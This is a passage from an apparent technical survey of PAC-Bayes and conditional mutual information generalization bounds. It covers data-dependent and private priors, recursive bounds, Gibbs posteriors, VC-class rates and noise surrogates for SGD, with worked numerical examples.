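Suppose σ = 0.01 and the noisy network has 3% error on the examples used in the bound. The table shows how the binary-KL bound at 95% confidence changes with the prior's centre, for plausible distances.

| Centre of the prior | Distance to trained weights | KL divergence, nats | Examples in the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 500,000 | 60,000 | 99.98% |
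| Random initialization | 1 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 15.4% |
| Weights trained on half the data | 0.3 | 450 | 30,000 | 7.0% |

The prior can be centred at the initialization without a penalty, because the software draws the initial weights before it sees any data. This removes the part of the weights' distance from zero that existed before training. In the last row, the divergence falls by another factor of eleven, but only half of the sample is left for computing the bound. If the same 450 nats could be used with all 60,000 examples, the bound would be 5.6% instead of 7.0%.

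### Learning the prior from part of the data

In 2007, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed using part of the data to choose the prior. The user splits the sample into two parts, trains a first network on part one and centres the prior on its weights. The final network may train on the whole sample, but the bound uses only part two for the empirical risk and the sample size, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains. The same proof applies because the prior doesn't depend on part two.

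If the data is split evenly between learning the prior and computing the bound, the learned prior must more than halve the divergence to improve the bound, ignoring small logarithmic terms. Ambroladze and colleagues found that it doesn't always do so. One way to waste less data is to swap the roles of the two parts and combine the results. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) does this for weighted votes of classifiers, following Mhammedi and colleagues (2019).

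*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a data-informed prior can be better than the average posterior Q̄, which nobody can compute. Q̄ is the best prior in expectation only if the bound uses the whole sample. If the bound leaves out a subset J of m examples, the best prior is the average posterior given those m examples. The expected divergence then falls from the mutual information I(W;S) to I(W;S|S_J), the information that the weights W carry about the rest of the sample S once S_J is known.

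For a bound that is linear in the divergence and gives its two terms a standard weighting, leaving out J pays if

I(W;S)/n − I(W;S|S_J)/(n − m) > b + ln(1/δ)·m/(n(n − m)).

Here b is the average amount by which the posterior's error on the remaining examples exceeds its error on the full sample. The left side is the reduction in information per example, which is large when the examples in J had an unusually strong influence on the final weights.

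Dziugaite and colleagues constructed an example in which the choice of prior determines whether the bound is vacuous. A linear classifier makes one pass over 100 examples with 1,000-dimensional inputs that are mostly noise. The step size at example t is 1/t, so the first example's noise enters the weights at full strength and the hundredth's at one hundredth. A prior chosen without the data cannot account for the early noise. Even with the best such prior, the expected bound is about 1.1, which is vacuous. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples lowers it to about 0.15.

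They then tested real networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). One run of SGD used the full sample and stopped when the training error reached a chosen level. Its final weights became the posterior's centre. A second run used only the first part of the sample, and its final weights became the prior's centre. Both runs started from the same initial weights and began with the same examples in the same order, which kept their final weights closer together.

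The best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work by Zhou and colleagues. For every network tested, the best bound came from a prior that used some data. Running SGD to a lower training error made the bounds looser, because the weights moved further in ways that the prior hadn't predicted. The experiment also compared these priors with ones that used fresh data from the same source to approximate the ideal prior. Once the prior used 40% of the training sample, the fresh data no longer brought its centre noticeably closer to the final weights.

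In another experiment they trained the posterior to minimize the bound itself. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centred at the initialization gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. A prior learned from 70% of the data lowered the test error to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10 the best posterior had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 16%.

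The 3.1% bound is weaker than the guarantee from an ordinary held-out test would be. The remaining 30% of MNIST is 18,000 examples, and if a predictor had not trained on them and had 2.2% error, testing it on that many would guarantee an error of at most about 2.5%. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that held-out data give tight certificates, but they prefer the PAC-Bayes bound because its size depends on how well an early part of the data predicts the final weights, which is a property of the algorithm that researchers can study.

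### Priors that depend on the whole source

The proof uses the prior's independence from the sample only to bound the exponential moment. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) stresses that the change of measure and Markov's inequality hold for any prior. If the exponential moment can be bounded another way, the prior can depend on the same data used to compute the bound.

The alternative is to keep the independence and let the prior depend on the unknown source distribution, as the average posterior does. Catoni used priors that give predictor f a weight proportional to e^(−τR(f)), where R(f) is its population risk and τ is a positive number. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2013) paired such a prior, P, with the posterior Q that uses the empirical risk r(f) in place of R(f). Adding the divergences in both directions cancels the unknown normalizing constants:

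KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) = τ[(R(Q) − r(Q)) − (R(P) − r(P))].

The right side contains only generalization gaps, which PAC-Bayes bounds limit in terms of KL(Q‖P). Solving for KL(Q‖P) gives an upper limit that does not contain the population risk and has leading term τ²/(2n). The method uses every example for both the posterior and the bound.

The drawback is that the limit depends only on τ and n, so it must hold for every source distribution, including one with random labels. In the MNIST experiments of Dziugaite and Roy (2018), *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, the posterior begins to overfit random labels heavily once τ exceeds the number of training examples. It does not overfit the true labels in this way, but the bound must still become vacuous because it also covers the random-label case.

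Their alternative lets the prior see the whole sample as long as no single example affects it much. An algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If a private algorithm chooses the prior, the binary-KL bound still holds with ln(4√n/δ) as its logarithmic term and with an extra charge per example of

ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

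With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 costs about as much as 7 additional nats of divergence, ε = 0.1 about 340, and ε = 1 about 30,000. (The version of the theorem in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) charges 2ε², which is several times more at ε = 0.1.)

A small ε restricts how well the prior can fit. If the loss is between 0 and 1, one draw from a distribution proportional to e^(−τr(f)) is private with ε = 2τ/n, so τ can be at most 3,000 when ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000. Exact draws are also impractical for networks. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a close enough approximation is sufficient. They used Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step, but could not verify how closely their runs approximated the distribution.

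On MNIST, with τ = 3,000 in the posterior, the test error was 12%, the bound with the private prior was 21%, and the bound of Lever and colleagues was 26%. At τ = 30,000, the test error fell to 7%, but the private bound rose to 35% and the Lever bound became vacuous. The private prior extends the range in which the bound is informative, but more accurate predictors still get worse guarantees.

### Reusing the data recursively

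After an ordinary data split, the bound doesn't account for how much data went into the prior. It treats a prior trained on 50 examples the same as one trained on 50,000, and if someone updates the prior several times, the final bound is based only on the last batch. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a "leaky processing pipeline".

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, repaired the leak by splitting the risk instead of only the data:

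R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P).

P is a prior built from part one of the sample, and γ is a number between 0 and 1, such as one half. The bracketed term compares the posterior with the prior and is bounded using part two. In the last term, P is itself a posterior relative to an earlier data-free prior. Because a posterior may depend on the data, the bound on R(P) can use the whole sample. Part one can be split repeatedly in the same way.

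The comparison in the bracket helps when Q and P tend to make errors on the same examples, because the difference between their losses then varies less than the losses themselves. The binary-KL bound doesn't get tighter when this difference has low variance, so Wu and colleagues break the difference into several yes-or-no quantities and bound each one.

The experiments compared three earlier procedures with recursion over two, four, six and eight parts, using 60,000 training images from each dataset. The table gives the recursive results for two and eight parts. One of the earlier procedures, by Mhammedi and colleagues, also learns a single reference predictor from the first half of the data and bounds how much worse the posterior is than that predictor.

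| Procedure | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Prior and reference predictor from half | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

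With the data split into two parts, the recursive bound is looser than the reference-predictor baseline, and it needs several rounds to become tighter. The eight parts grew from 469 examples to 30,000, so the early rounds found a roughly good distribution using few examples. By the last round, the divergence from the preceding distribution was only 0.0006 nats per example. Because γ = ½, half of the previous round's 16.6% bound carries over, and these 8.3 percentage points make up more than half of the final 15.8% bound.

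All these networks perform poorly by MNIST standards. Dziugaite and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 3.1% using a data-split prior with a different network and training procedure. The experiment therefore shows that recursion improves on splitting under matched conditions, but not that it gives the tightest bound available.

### Priors that count bits

If the set of predictors is countable, the posterior can put all its weight on a single predictor f, and the divergence is then ln(1/P(f)). A code suggests a natural prior. Suppose that each predictor has a binary description and that no description is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−length) then sum to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities, and

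KL(Q‖P) = (length of f's description in bits) × ln 2.

A predictor with a 10,000-bit description adds 6,931 nats to the bound's complexity term. With 60,000 examples and a training error of 3%, the bound is 18.6%. A million weights at 32 bits each would add 22 million nats, so the approach works only for networks that can be heavily compressed. The user must fix the code before seeing the examples used in the bound, but can choose one that assigns short descriptions to the kinds of network they expect training to produce.

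The code can also describe changes from a reference network. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) does this for networks whose weights are single bits. It trains a reference network on one part of the data, and the prior flips each of the reference's N bits independently with probability p. If the final network differs from the reference in h bits, then

KL(Q‖P) = h ln(1/p) + (N − h) ln(1/(1 − p)).

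If 1,000 of a million bits changed, p = 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 7,907 nats, or about 11,400 bits, which is roughly the length of a list of the changed bits. Without the reference, a uniform prior over all settings of the million bits would give 693,000 nats. Since the posterior is a single setting, the guarantee applies to the network that training returns, with no added noise.

### The posterior that minimizes the bound

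So far the posterior has been centred on a trained network. For a given prior and a fixed λ, the lowest value of Catoni's bound comes from the Gibbs posterior G, which weights predictor f in proportion to P(f)e^(−λr(f)). Let Z be the average of e^(−λr(f)) over the prior. Setting φ = −λr in the identity that proved the change-of-measure formula gives

r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = [KL(Q‖G) − ln Z]/λ.

The bound depends on Q only through the left side, and KL(Q‖G) is zero exactly when Q = G. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimizer, and the minimum of the left side is −(ln Z)/λ. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) proves that the sharper form of Catoni's bound has the same minimizer, because that form also increases with the left side.

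For example, suppose two predictors have equal prior probability, one makes no training errors, the other is wrong on half the training examples, and λ = 10. The Gibbs posterior puts 99.3% of its weight on the better predictor, and its average training error plus KL/λ is 0.0686, where KL is its divergence from the prior. That sum is 0.0693 if all the weight goes on the better predictor and 0.25 if the posterior equals the prior.

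The formula also shows what the bound charges for. If a fraction v of the prior consists of predictors with training risk at most t, then Z is at least v·e^(−λt), so the minimum is at most

t + ln(1/v)/λ.

The complexity term in the bound is log(1/v), where v is the prior probability of the set of good predictors. With a code-length prior, v is large when a good predictor has a short description, and with a continuous prior, it is large when good weights occupy a wide, flat region.

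Bayes' rule gives a Gibbs posterior with λ = n when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For a large network, the normalizing constant Z is usually impossible to compute because it is an average over all settings of the weights. Alquier describes a common compromise, which is to minimize the same bound over Gaussian distributions only. This leads back to the formulas at the start of this section.

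### What redundant parameters cost

The rate at which the Gibbs posterior's excess risk falls with n depends on how quickly v shrinks as the required accuracy rises. Suppose the prior is uniform over a single parameter w between −1 and 1, and the excess risk is w². The fraction of the prior with excess risk below 1/n is then 1/√n, so the complexity term is ½ ln n nats. With d parameters that all affect the risk in this way, the term grows to about (d/2) ln n. When d is comparable to n, the term is not small even after it is divided by n.

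The KL term is smaller when parameters are redundant. Suppose a predictor uses only the product of its two parameters, a and b, and its excess risk is (ab)², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. With n = 60,000, about 2.7% of the prior has excess risk below 1/n, and restricting the prior to those settings gives a KL term of 3.6 nats. If the excess risk were a² + b², the KL term would be 11.2 nats.

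Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models of this sort. Its central quantity is the *real log canonical threshold* (RLCT), which replaces d/2 as the multiplier of ln n. It is never more than d/2 and can be far smaller. Watanabe's results describe the limit of ever larger samples. Wang and Yang used PAC-Bayes bounds to obtain one for finite samples. Under a Bernstein-type condition on the loss, and with λ equal to a small constant times n, the Gibbs posterior's average excess risk is with high probability at most

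(constant/n) × [RLCT × ln n + ln(2/δ) + C],

where C does not depend on n. The rate is therefore ln n/n, even if the model has many redundant parameters.

They apply the theorem to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a smaller network of the same type generated the data, up to noise, the RLCT is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network, however large the trained network is. If that smallest network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so the RLCT is at most 30.5. A trained network with 1,000 hidden units has 12,001 parameters, so the classical value, half the parameter count, would be about 6,000.

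The real log canonical threshold (RLCT) can be calculated exactly for the problem of filling in a large table from a few noisy entries. For a table of 1,000 users by 20 items with true rank 2, modelled as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10, the RLCT is 1,090, while half the number of parameters is 5,100.

The constants are much less favourable than the rate. For squared error with predictions between −1 and 1, the factor in front is at least 128, so the RLCT term alone comes to about 0.72 in the small ReLU example with 60,000 observations. That is far too large for a useful certificate. The additive constant C can also be large. For the table problem, Wang and Yang's limit on C grows with the square of the inner dimension times the sum of the table's sides, so it grows faster than the number of parameters. The RLCT term dominates that limit only when ln n is large compared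 with the inner dimension, which can require an enormous sample.

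## What do conditional PAC-Bayes bounds add?

For some easy learning problems, no prior that is independent of the sample keeps the KL divergence small. Conditional PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by letting the prior depend on the training examples mixed with an equal number of unused ones. They give guarantees within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for every class of finite VC dimension, which the standard bounds can't do.

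### An easy problem that standard bounds miss

A threshold classifier labels a number positive if it lies above some cut-off and negative otherwise. Suppose some threshold labels every example correctly. Then fewer than 50 examples are enough for any algorithm that returns a threshold with no training errors to reach an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however many different inputs are possible.

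Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that the standard bound cannot give such a guarantee. Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to N, let n be the sample size (at least 2), and pick any γ between 0 and 1. Define

Φ = log⁽ⁿ⁾(N) / (10n/γ)^(3n),

where log⁽ⁿ⁾ means taking the logarithm n times in a row. For every algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior Q, there is a source distribution, which some threshold labels perfectly, with the following property. For every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

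KL(Q‖P) ≥ Ω̃((γ²/n²) log(Φ/n)) or R(Q) > 1/2 − γ − n/Φ.

The symbol Ω̃ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For a fixed n, Φ grows without limit as N grows. So if the inputs can be any whole number, then for every algorithm and every value B, there is a source distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds B or the error exceeds 25%.

The source distribution depends on the algorithm, but the prior may depend on the source distribution. So even the average posterior, which is the best prior in expectation, doesn't help.

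The proof finds a subset of the numbers on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of its examples, not on their values. Such a subset exists by Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable patterns in large structures. The hard source draws its inputs uniformly from this subset, and the true threshold is in the middle of the subset.

The probability that a predictor drawn from the posterior labels a new input x positive depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below x, so it can change noticeably only where x passes a training example. An accurate posterior must switch from mostly negative to mostly positive labels somewhere, so this probability jumps by at least γ/(2n) at one of the n examples. The jump moves with that example, so anyone who can draw repeatedly from the posterior can locate the example by binary search. But the example could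 lie almost anywhere in a long interval, and no fixed prior can favour every location, so the posterior's divergence from the prior is often large.

No single data distribution is hard for every algorithm. If we know how the inputs are distributed, we can restrict the algorithm to 100 thresholds placed at the percentiles of that distribution. One of them disagrees with the true threshold on at most 1% of inputs, and with a uniform prior over them, the KL divergence between posterior and prior is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

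Livni and Moran say the weak dependence on N is perhaps the biggest caveat to their result. With two examples and γ = 1/4, Φ exceeds 1 only if log log N exceeds 80⁶, about 262 billion. For 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a divergence of at most about 44 nats. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the binary-KL form then guarantees an error of at most about 5% at 95% confidence. The standard bound is therefore usable on a computer, but this guarantee gets looser as numerical precision increases, even though the problem gets no harder.

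Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, had already proved a related result for mutual information. For every algorithm that always returns a threshold with no training errors, there is a source distribution under which the output carries at least a constant times log log N/n² bits about the sample. This lower bound again grows slowly with N. If the algorithm picks at random among the thresholds with no training errors, its output never carries more than log log N bits plus a constant, and for 64-bit inputs log log N is 6.

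Mutual information can be infinite when inputs are continuous, as it was for the average of a normal sample. It is also infinite for the rule that puts the threshold at the smallest positive training example, because specifying that real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) point out in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that revealing a single example does not harm generalization, so mutual information measures the wrong thing.

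### The supersample

Steinke and Zakynthinou instead ask how well someone who knows a pool of examples could tell from the algorithm's output which ones it trained on. The pool, called the *supersample*, consists of n pairs of examples drawn from the source. A fair coin flip decides which example in each pair goes into the training set. The n remaining examples, called ghost examples, are used only in the analysis, so nobody has to collect them.

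Here is a supersample with n = 3, for inputs between 0 and 1 and a true threshold of 0.5:

| Pair | If heads, train on | If tails, train on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 (negative) | 0.62 (positive) |
| 2 | 0.74 (positive) | 0.18 (negative) |
| 3 | 0.55 (positive) | 0.90 (positive) |

The three coins can land in eight ways. Each gives a different training set, but the rule that returns the smallest positive example has only four possible outputs:

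| Learned threshold | Coin outcomes that give it | Probability | Information about the coins, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1/8 | 2.08 |

An output of 0.55 shows only that the third coin landed heads, while an output of 0.90 shows how all three coins landed. On average, the output carries 1.21 nats of information about the coins.

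The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) of an algorithm is this quantity averaged over supersamples:

CMI = I(W; U | Z),

where W is the learned predictor, U is the list of coin flips and Z is the supersample. Since n fair coins hold only n ln 2 nats of uncertainty, CMI can't exceed n ln 2. An algorithm that ignores its data has a CMI of zero. One that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of about k ln 2, even if each example is a real number with infinitely many digits.

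For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average generalization gap is at most √(2·CMI/n). If the algorithm never makes a training error, its average population risk is at most CMI/(n ln 2).

For thresholds, the smallest-positive rule makes no training errors and has a CMI that stays constant as n grows. We can find its output by going through the positive examples in the supersample from the smallest upwards and stopping at the first one in the training set. Each step requires at most one new coin, which ends the search with probability 1/2. The expected number of coins used is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. This limits the CMI to 2 ln 2 nats and the average population risk to 2/n. The true average risk is at most 1/(n + 1), so the bound is loose by a factor of about two.

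CMI is an average, so a small value does not rule out rare failures. For example, if an algorithm memorizes its sample with probability 1% and otherwise returns a fixed predictor, its CMI is only about 1% of the maximum, even though it fails completely when it memorizes. A high-confidence guarantee requires going back to PAC-Bayes bounds.

### A prior that sees the supersample

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) lets the prior depend on the supersample as long as swapping the members of any pair leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior can't depend on which member of each pair the algorithm trained on.

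Once we fix the supersample, the coins are the only remaining source of randomness in the training set, and the prior is independent of them. The coins can therefore replace the sample in the usual proof. With this small change, the proof bounds the difference between the average loss on the ghost examples and the average loss on the training examples. Averaging over the ghost examples then turns the loss on them into the population risk.

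The prior that minimizes the average divergence is the average of the algorithm's output over all 2ⁿ possible selections. In the example with n = 3, it gives the four thresholds probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the algorithm returns 0.62, the posterior puts all its weight on a predictor with prior probability 1/4, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The last column of the table above therefore also lists the KL divergences, and their average is the CMI.

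This is the same argument that led from the average posterior to mutual information, applied within one supersample. Because the prior covers at most 2ⁿ outputs, the divergence is finite without added noise, even for an algorithm that returns a single setting of continuous weights.

Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because it depends on ghost examples that don't exist. For some algorithms, however, a simpler prior gives a bound on the divergence that holds for every supersample, so the user doesn't need the ghost examples.

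### Near-optimal rates for VC classes

Such a limit exists for any class of finite VC dimension d. The proof works by counting how many different predictors the algorithm could return from one supersample. It requires the algorithm to have a property that Steinke and Zakynthinou call *global consistency*. This means that the algorithm returns the same predictor again if the training data are relabelled with that predictor's outputs and any further examples, labelled in the same way, are added. An algorithm has this property if it minimizes the training error and breaks ties by a fixed ordering of the class.

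Each possible output then corresponds to a different way of labelling the 2n inputs in the supersample. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label them in at most e²nᵈ ways. The CMI is at most the logarithm of that number:

CMI ≤ d ln n + 2.

Grünwald and colleagues give a similar limit, d ln(2n), on the divergence for every supersample. With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, the limit on CMI is 112 nats, compared with a maximum possible value of 41,589. The average generalization gap is then at most 6.1 percentage points, and an algorithm with no training errors has an average risk of at most 0.27%. Neither bound depends on the number of possible inputs.

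The ln n factor is usually the only loss compared with the best known rates. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that the factor was unnecessary. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) showed that it is unnecessary for some algorithms but not in general. For some VC classes, no algorithm that returns members of the class has a CMI bounded by a function of the VC dimension d alone.

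The main positive case for conditional PAC-Bayes bounds is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the hyperplane that leaves the widest margin. In d dimensions, the hyperplane depends on at most d + 1 of the n training examples, and removing any of the others doesn't change it. If the classes are separable, this stability gives a conditional mutual information (CMI) of at most 2(d + 1) ln 2, with no ln n factor. The average risk is then at most 2(d + 1)/n, which matches the best possible rate up to a constant.

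### Fast rates with noisy labels

The binary-KL bound shrinks as 1/n only when the training error is close to zero. If the source flips 10% of the labels at random, no predictor has a small error, and the standard bounds on the gap shrink only as 1/√n. Grünwald and colleagues get faster rates by using the excess risk, which can be small even when the risk isn't.

They assume a graded form of the Bernstein condition. Let f* be the best predictor in the class. For some B ≥ 1 and some β between 0 and 1, every predictor f must satisfy

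E[(loss of f − loss of f*)²] ≤ B·(R(f) − R(f*))^β.

Every bounded loss meets the condition with β = 0. Squared error on a bounded range and classification with random label flips both meet it with β = 1. In the label-flip example, if f and f* disagree on a fraction u of inputs, the left side of the condition is u and the excess risk of f is 0.8u, so B = 1.25 is enough.

The bound on the average generalization gap is

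min(1, 2β)·(average empirical excess risk) + 4·(K/(nη))^(1/(2−β)).

The empirical excess risk is the posterior's training error minus that of f*, K is the average divergence, and η is the smaller of 1/4 and 1/(7.2B). The formula assumes that K is less than nη. The exponent rises from 1/2 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1. For an algorithm that minimizes the training error, the empirical excess risk is zero or negative, because f* can't have a lower training error.

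The key step in the proof is an inequality for a single pair of examples. Let a be the excess loss on the ghost example and b the excess loss on the training example. The inequality bounds the exponential moment of a − b using only a². Because the ghost example wasn't used in training, the Bernstein condition applies to a² and bounds it by the excess risk. Earlier proofs also had a b² term, which the condition doesn't control and which could be made negligible only at the slower rate.

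For thresholds with 10% of labels flipped, K is at most ln(2n), and the limits on the average gap are as follows.

| Examples | Slow rate, √(2 ln(2n)/n) | Fast rate, 36 ln(2n)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54% | 0.05% |

The fast rate has a much larger constant, so it gives the smaller bound only above about 6,100 examples.

A high-probability bound on the gap cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, because even for one fixed predictor, the average loss on n examples fluctuates by about that much. The high-probability version of the theorem therefore has a separate term of order ln(1/δ)/√n that does not involve the divergence. Separating the terms helps when the divergence grows with the sample size. If the divergence grows as √n and β = 1, a standard square-root bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), whereas the new bound shrinks as 1/√n.

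The constants in this version are too large for certificates. In the label-flip example, with 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the separate term alone is about 2.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 42 million examples.

### Measuring less of the output

An algorithm that minimizes the training error can have a high CMI even when the VC dimension is low. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a threshold learner that encodes the whole training set in the last digits of its output. In the example with n = 3, instead of 0.55 it might return 0.5499 followed by digits that encode the training examples. The predictions on all six examples stay the same, but the information about the coins rises from 1.21 nats to the maximum of 2.08.

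*Evaluated CMI* (eCMI) avoids this by measuring only the information that the losses on the 2n supersample examples give about the coins. Hidden digits don't affect the losses, so the eCMI of this learner is still 1.21 nats. Haghifam and colleagues prove that eCMI is at most d ln(6n) for any algorithm whose outputs come from a class of VC dimension d, with no consistency condition. However, eCMI depends on the loss function, while one CMI bound covers every bounded loss.

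The individual-sample approach described earlier can also be applied to the coins one at a time. For example, if an algorithm's output depends only on whether the number of heads is even or odd, it carries ln 2 nats of information about the coins jointly but none about any single coin.

These quantities obey the following inequalities:

- eCMI ≤ CMI ≤ I(W;S), the ordinary mutual information.
- The information about each coin or example separately, added up, is at most the information about all of them jointly.

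Either eCMI or individual-sample CMI can be the larger of the two. The hidden digits raise individual-sample CMI but not eCMI, while the even-or-odd algorithm can have zero individual-sample CMI and positive eCMI. A smaller information term also doesn't always give a smaller bound, because the constants differ. The square-root bound is √(I(W;S)/(2n)) with mutual information and √(2·CMI/n) with CMI, so CMI gives the smaller bound only if it is less than a quarter of the mutual information.

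### Evaluated CMI with no training errors

Haghifam and colleagues show that, for algorithms that never make a training error, the average population risk goes to zero as the sample size n grows if and only if eCMI/n does.

A short calculation for the 0–1 loss shows why. Let R be the average population risk. Within each pair, the training example has zero loss, so any error must be on the ghost example, and its position then reveals the coin. This happens in a fraction R of pairs on average, so the losses carry at least nR ln 2 nats about the coins. In the other direction, the losses can't carry more information than their own entropy, which is at most h(R) + R ln 2 per pair, where h(R) = −R ln R − (1 − R) ln(1 − R). Together,

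R ln 2 ≤ eCMI/n ≤ h(R) + R ln 2.

Both ends go to zero exactly when R does. The left inequality is also a risk bound, R ≤ eCMI/(n ln 2), which is slightly tighter than the 1.5·eCMI/n that Steinke and Zakynthinou proved. But the two ends can be far apart, so if the true risk is 1%, this bound could be as high as 9.1%.

The equivalence has limited use as an explanation of why the risk is small, because when there are no training errors, eCMI is close to a restatement of how many ghost examples the predictor gets wrong. An explanation still requires bounding eCMI in another way, such as by counting labellings in a VC class. For gradient descent on some convex problems, the known methods give bounds that don't shrink at the right rate, though projecting the weights onto fewer dimensions first can help.

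### Block-sample bounds

Frey and colleagues reduce the divergence without a supersample. They call their results MAC-Bayes bounds, for "mean approximately correct", because they limit the average gap over samples. They split the n training examples into J blocks of equal size. For block j, let Q_j be the distribution of the learned predictor given that block alone, averaged over everything the other blocks might contain. For losses between 0 and 1 and any prior P that doesn't depend on the data,

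kl(E[r(W)]‖E[R(W)]) ≤ (1/n)·(sum over the J blocks of the average KL(Q_j‖P)).

By Pinsker's inequality, the average gap is at most the square root of half the right-hand side. The paper has 4n where this gives 2n, but the paper's smaller bound fails in simple cases. Using a single block recovers the earlier bound on the average gap. Using blocks of one example with the best prior gives an individual-sample bound.

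The test case is the earlier example of averaging n normal observations, here with variance 1. With more than one block, the bound becomes finite because the unseen blocks spread out the distribution of the average. The best prior is normal, centred on the true mean, with variance 1/n. With this prior, each block of m examples contributes ½ ln(n/(n − m)) nats.

A prior that is not centred where the best prior is adds its divergence from the best prior once for every block. The table gives bounds on the average gap for n = 100, using a squared error capped at 1. In the last column, the prior's centre is wrong by 0.045.

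| Block size | Number of blocks | Bound, best prior | Bound, prior off by 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Small blocks are best when the prior is ideal, but they multiply the effect of a small error in it. Since the ideal prior depends on the unknown mean, larger blocks are safer here.

Frey and colleagues also show that a similar bound cannot, in general, hold with high probability. Their counterexample rules out any PAC-Bayes version that both depends on the failure probability δ only through ln(1/δ) and shrinks faster than 1/log n whenever the average bound shrinks as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, at n = 1,000,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.1%, while 1/ln n is about 7%.

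Averaging can hide failures because large positive gaps on some samples can cancel large negative gaps on others. Q_j also averages over the other blocks, and this can hide overfitting that depends on several blocks jointly. The conditional PAC-Bayes bound avoids the second problem because its divergence uses the posterior from the whole training sample. The bound also holds with a ln(1/δ) term.

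## How can the bounds be applied to SGD, which outputs a single predictor?

Once we fix the data, the initial weights and the order of the examples, SGD always returns the same weights, so the posterior Q is a single point. Its KL divergence from any continuous prior is infinite, as it was for the average of a normal sample, so the bound is useless.

With a continuous prior, the divergence is infinite even if SGD shuffles the examples at random. From a fixed starting point, SGD can visit n examples in only finitely many orders, so it has finitely many possible outputs, and the prior gives them zero total probability. A code-length prior gives single points positive probability, but it needs a network that compresses well. Ben London (2017) instead put the prior and posterior on the order in which SGD draws its examples, an approach discussed in a later section.

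Most other methods add Gaussian noise to the final weights, during training, or only in the proof.

### Noise on the final weights

Let w be the weights that SGD returns, and let w̃ be the same weights plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy version is a *surrogate*, an altered algorithm that stands in for SGD in the analysis. Adding and subtracting its risks gives

R(w) − r(w) = [R(w̃) − r(w̃)] + [R(w) − R(w̃)] + [r(w̃) − r(w)],

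where the terms with w̃ are averages over the noise. A PAC-Bayes bound controls the surrogate's gap, the first bracket. If the prior is centred at the initial weights w₀ and has the same noise level, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). The other two brackets are *residual terms*, which measure how much the noise changes the population risk and the empirical risk.

We can measure how much the noise changes the empirical risk by running noisy copies of the network on the training data. Measuring the change in population risk takes new data, so a theorem usually has to make an assumption about that change.

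Increasing the noise level σ shrinks the bound's complexity term but lets the noise change the risks more. Suppose training moved the weights by a distance of 1, there are 60,000 examples, and the noise changes each of the two risks by at most 50σ². The table uses the square-root bound and omits its small logarithmic terms.

| Noise σ | KL divergence, nats | Bound on surrogate's gap | Residual terms | Total |
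|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 204% | 0.01% | 204% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 20.4% | 1% | 21.4% |
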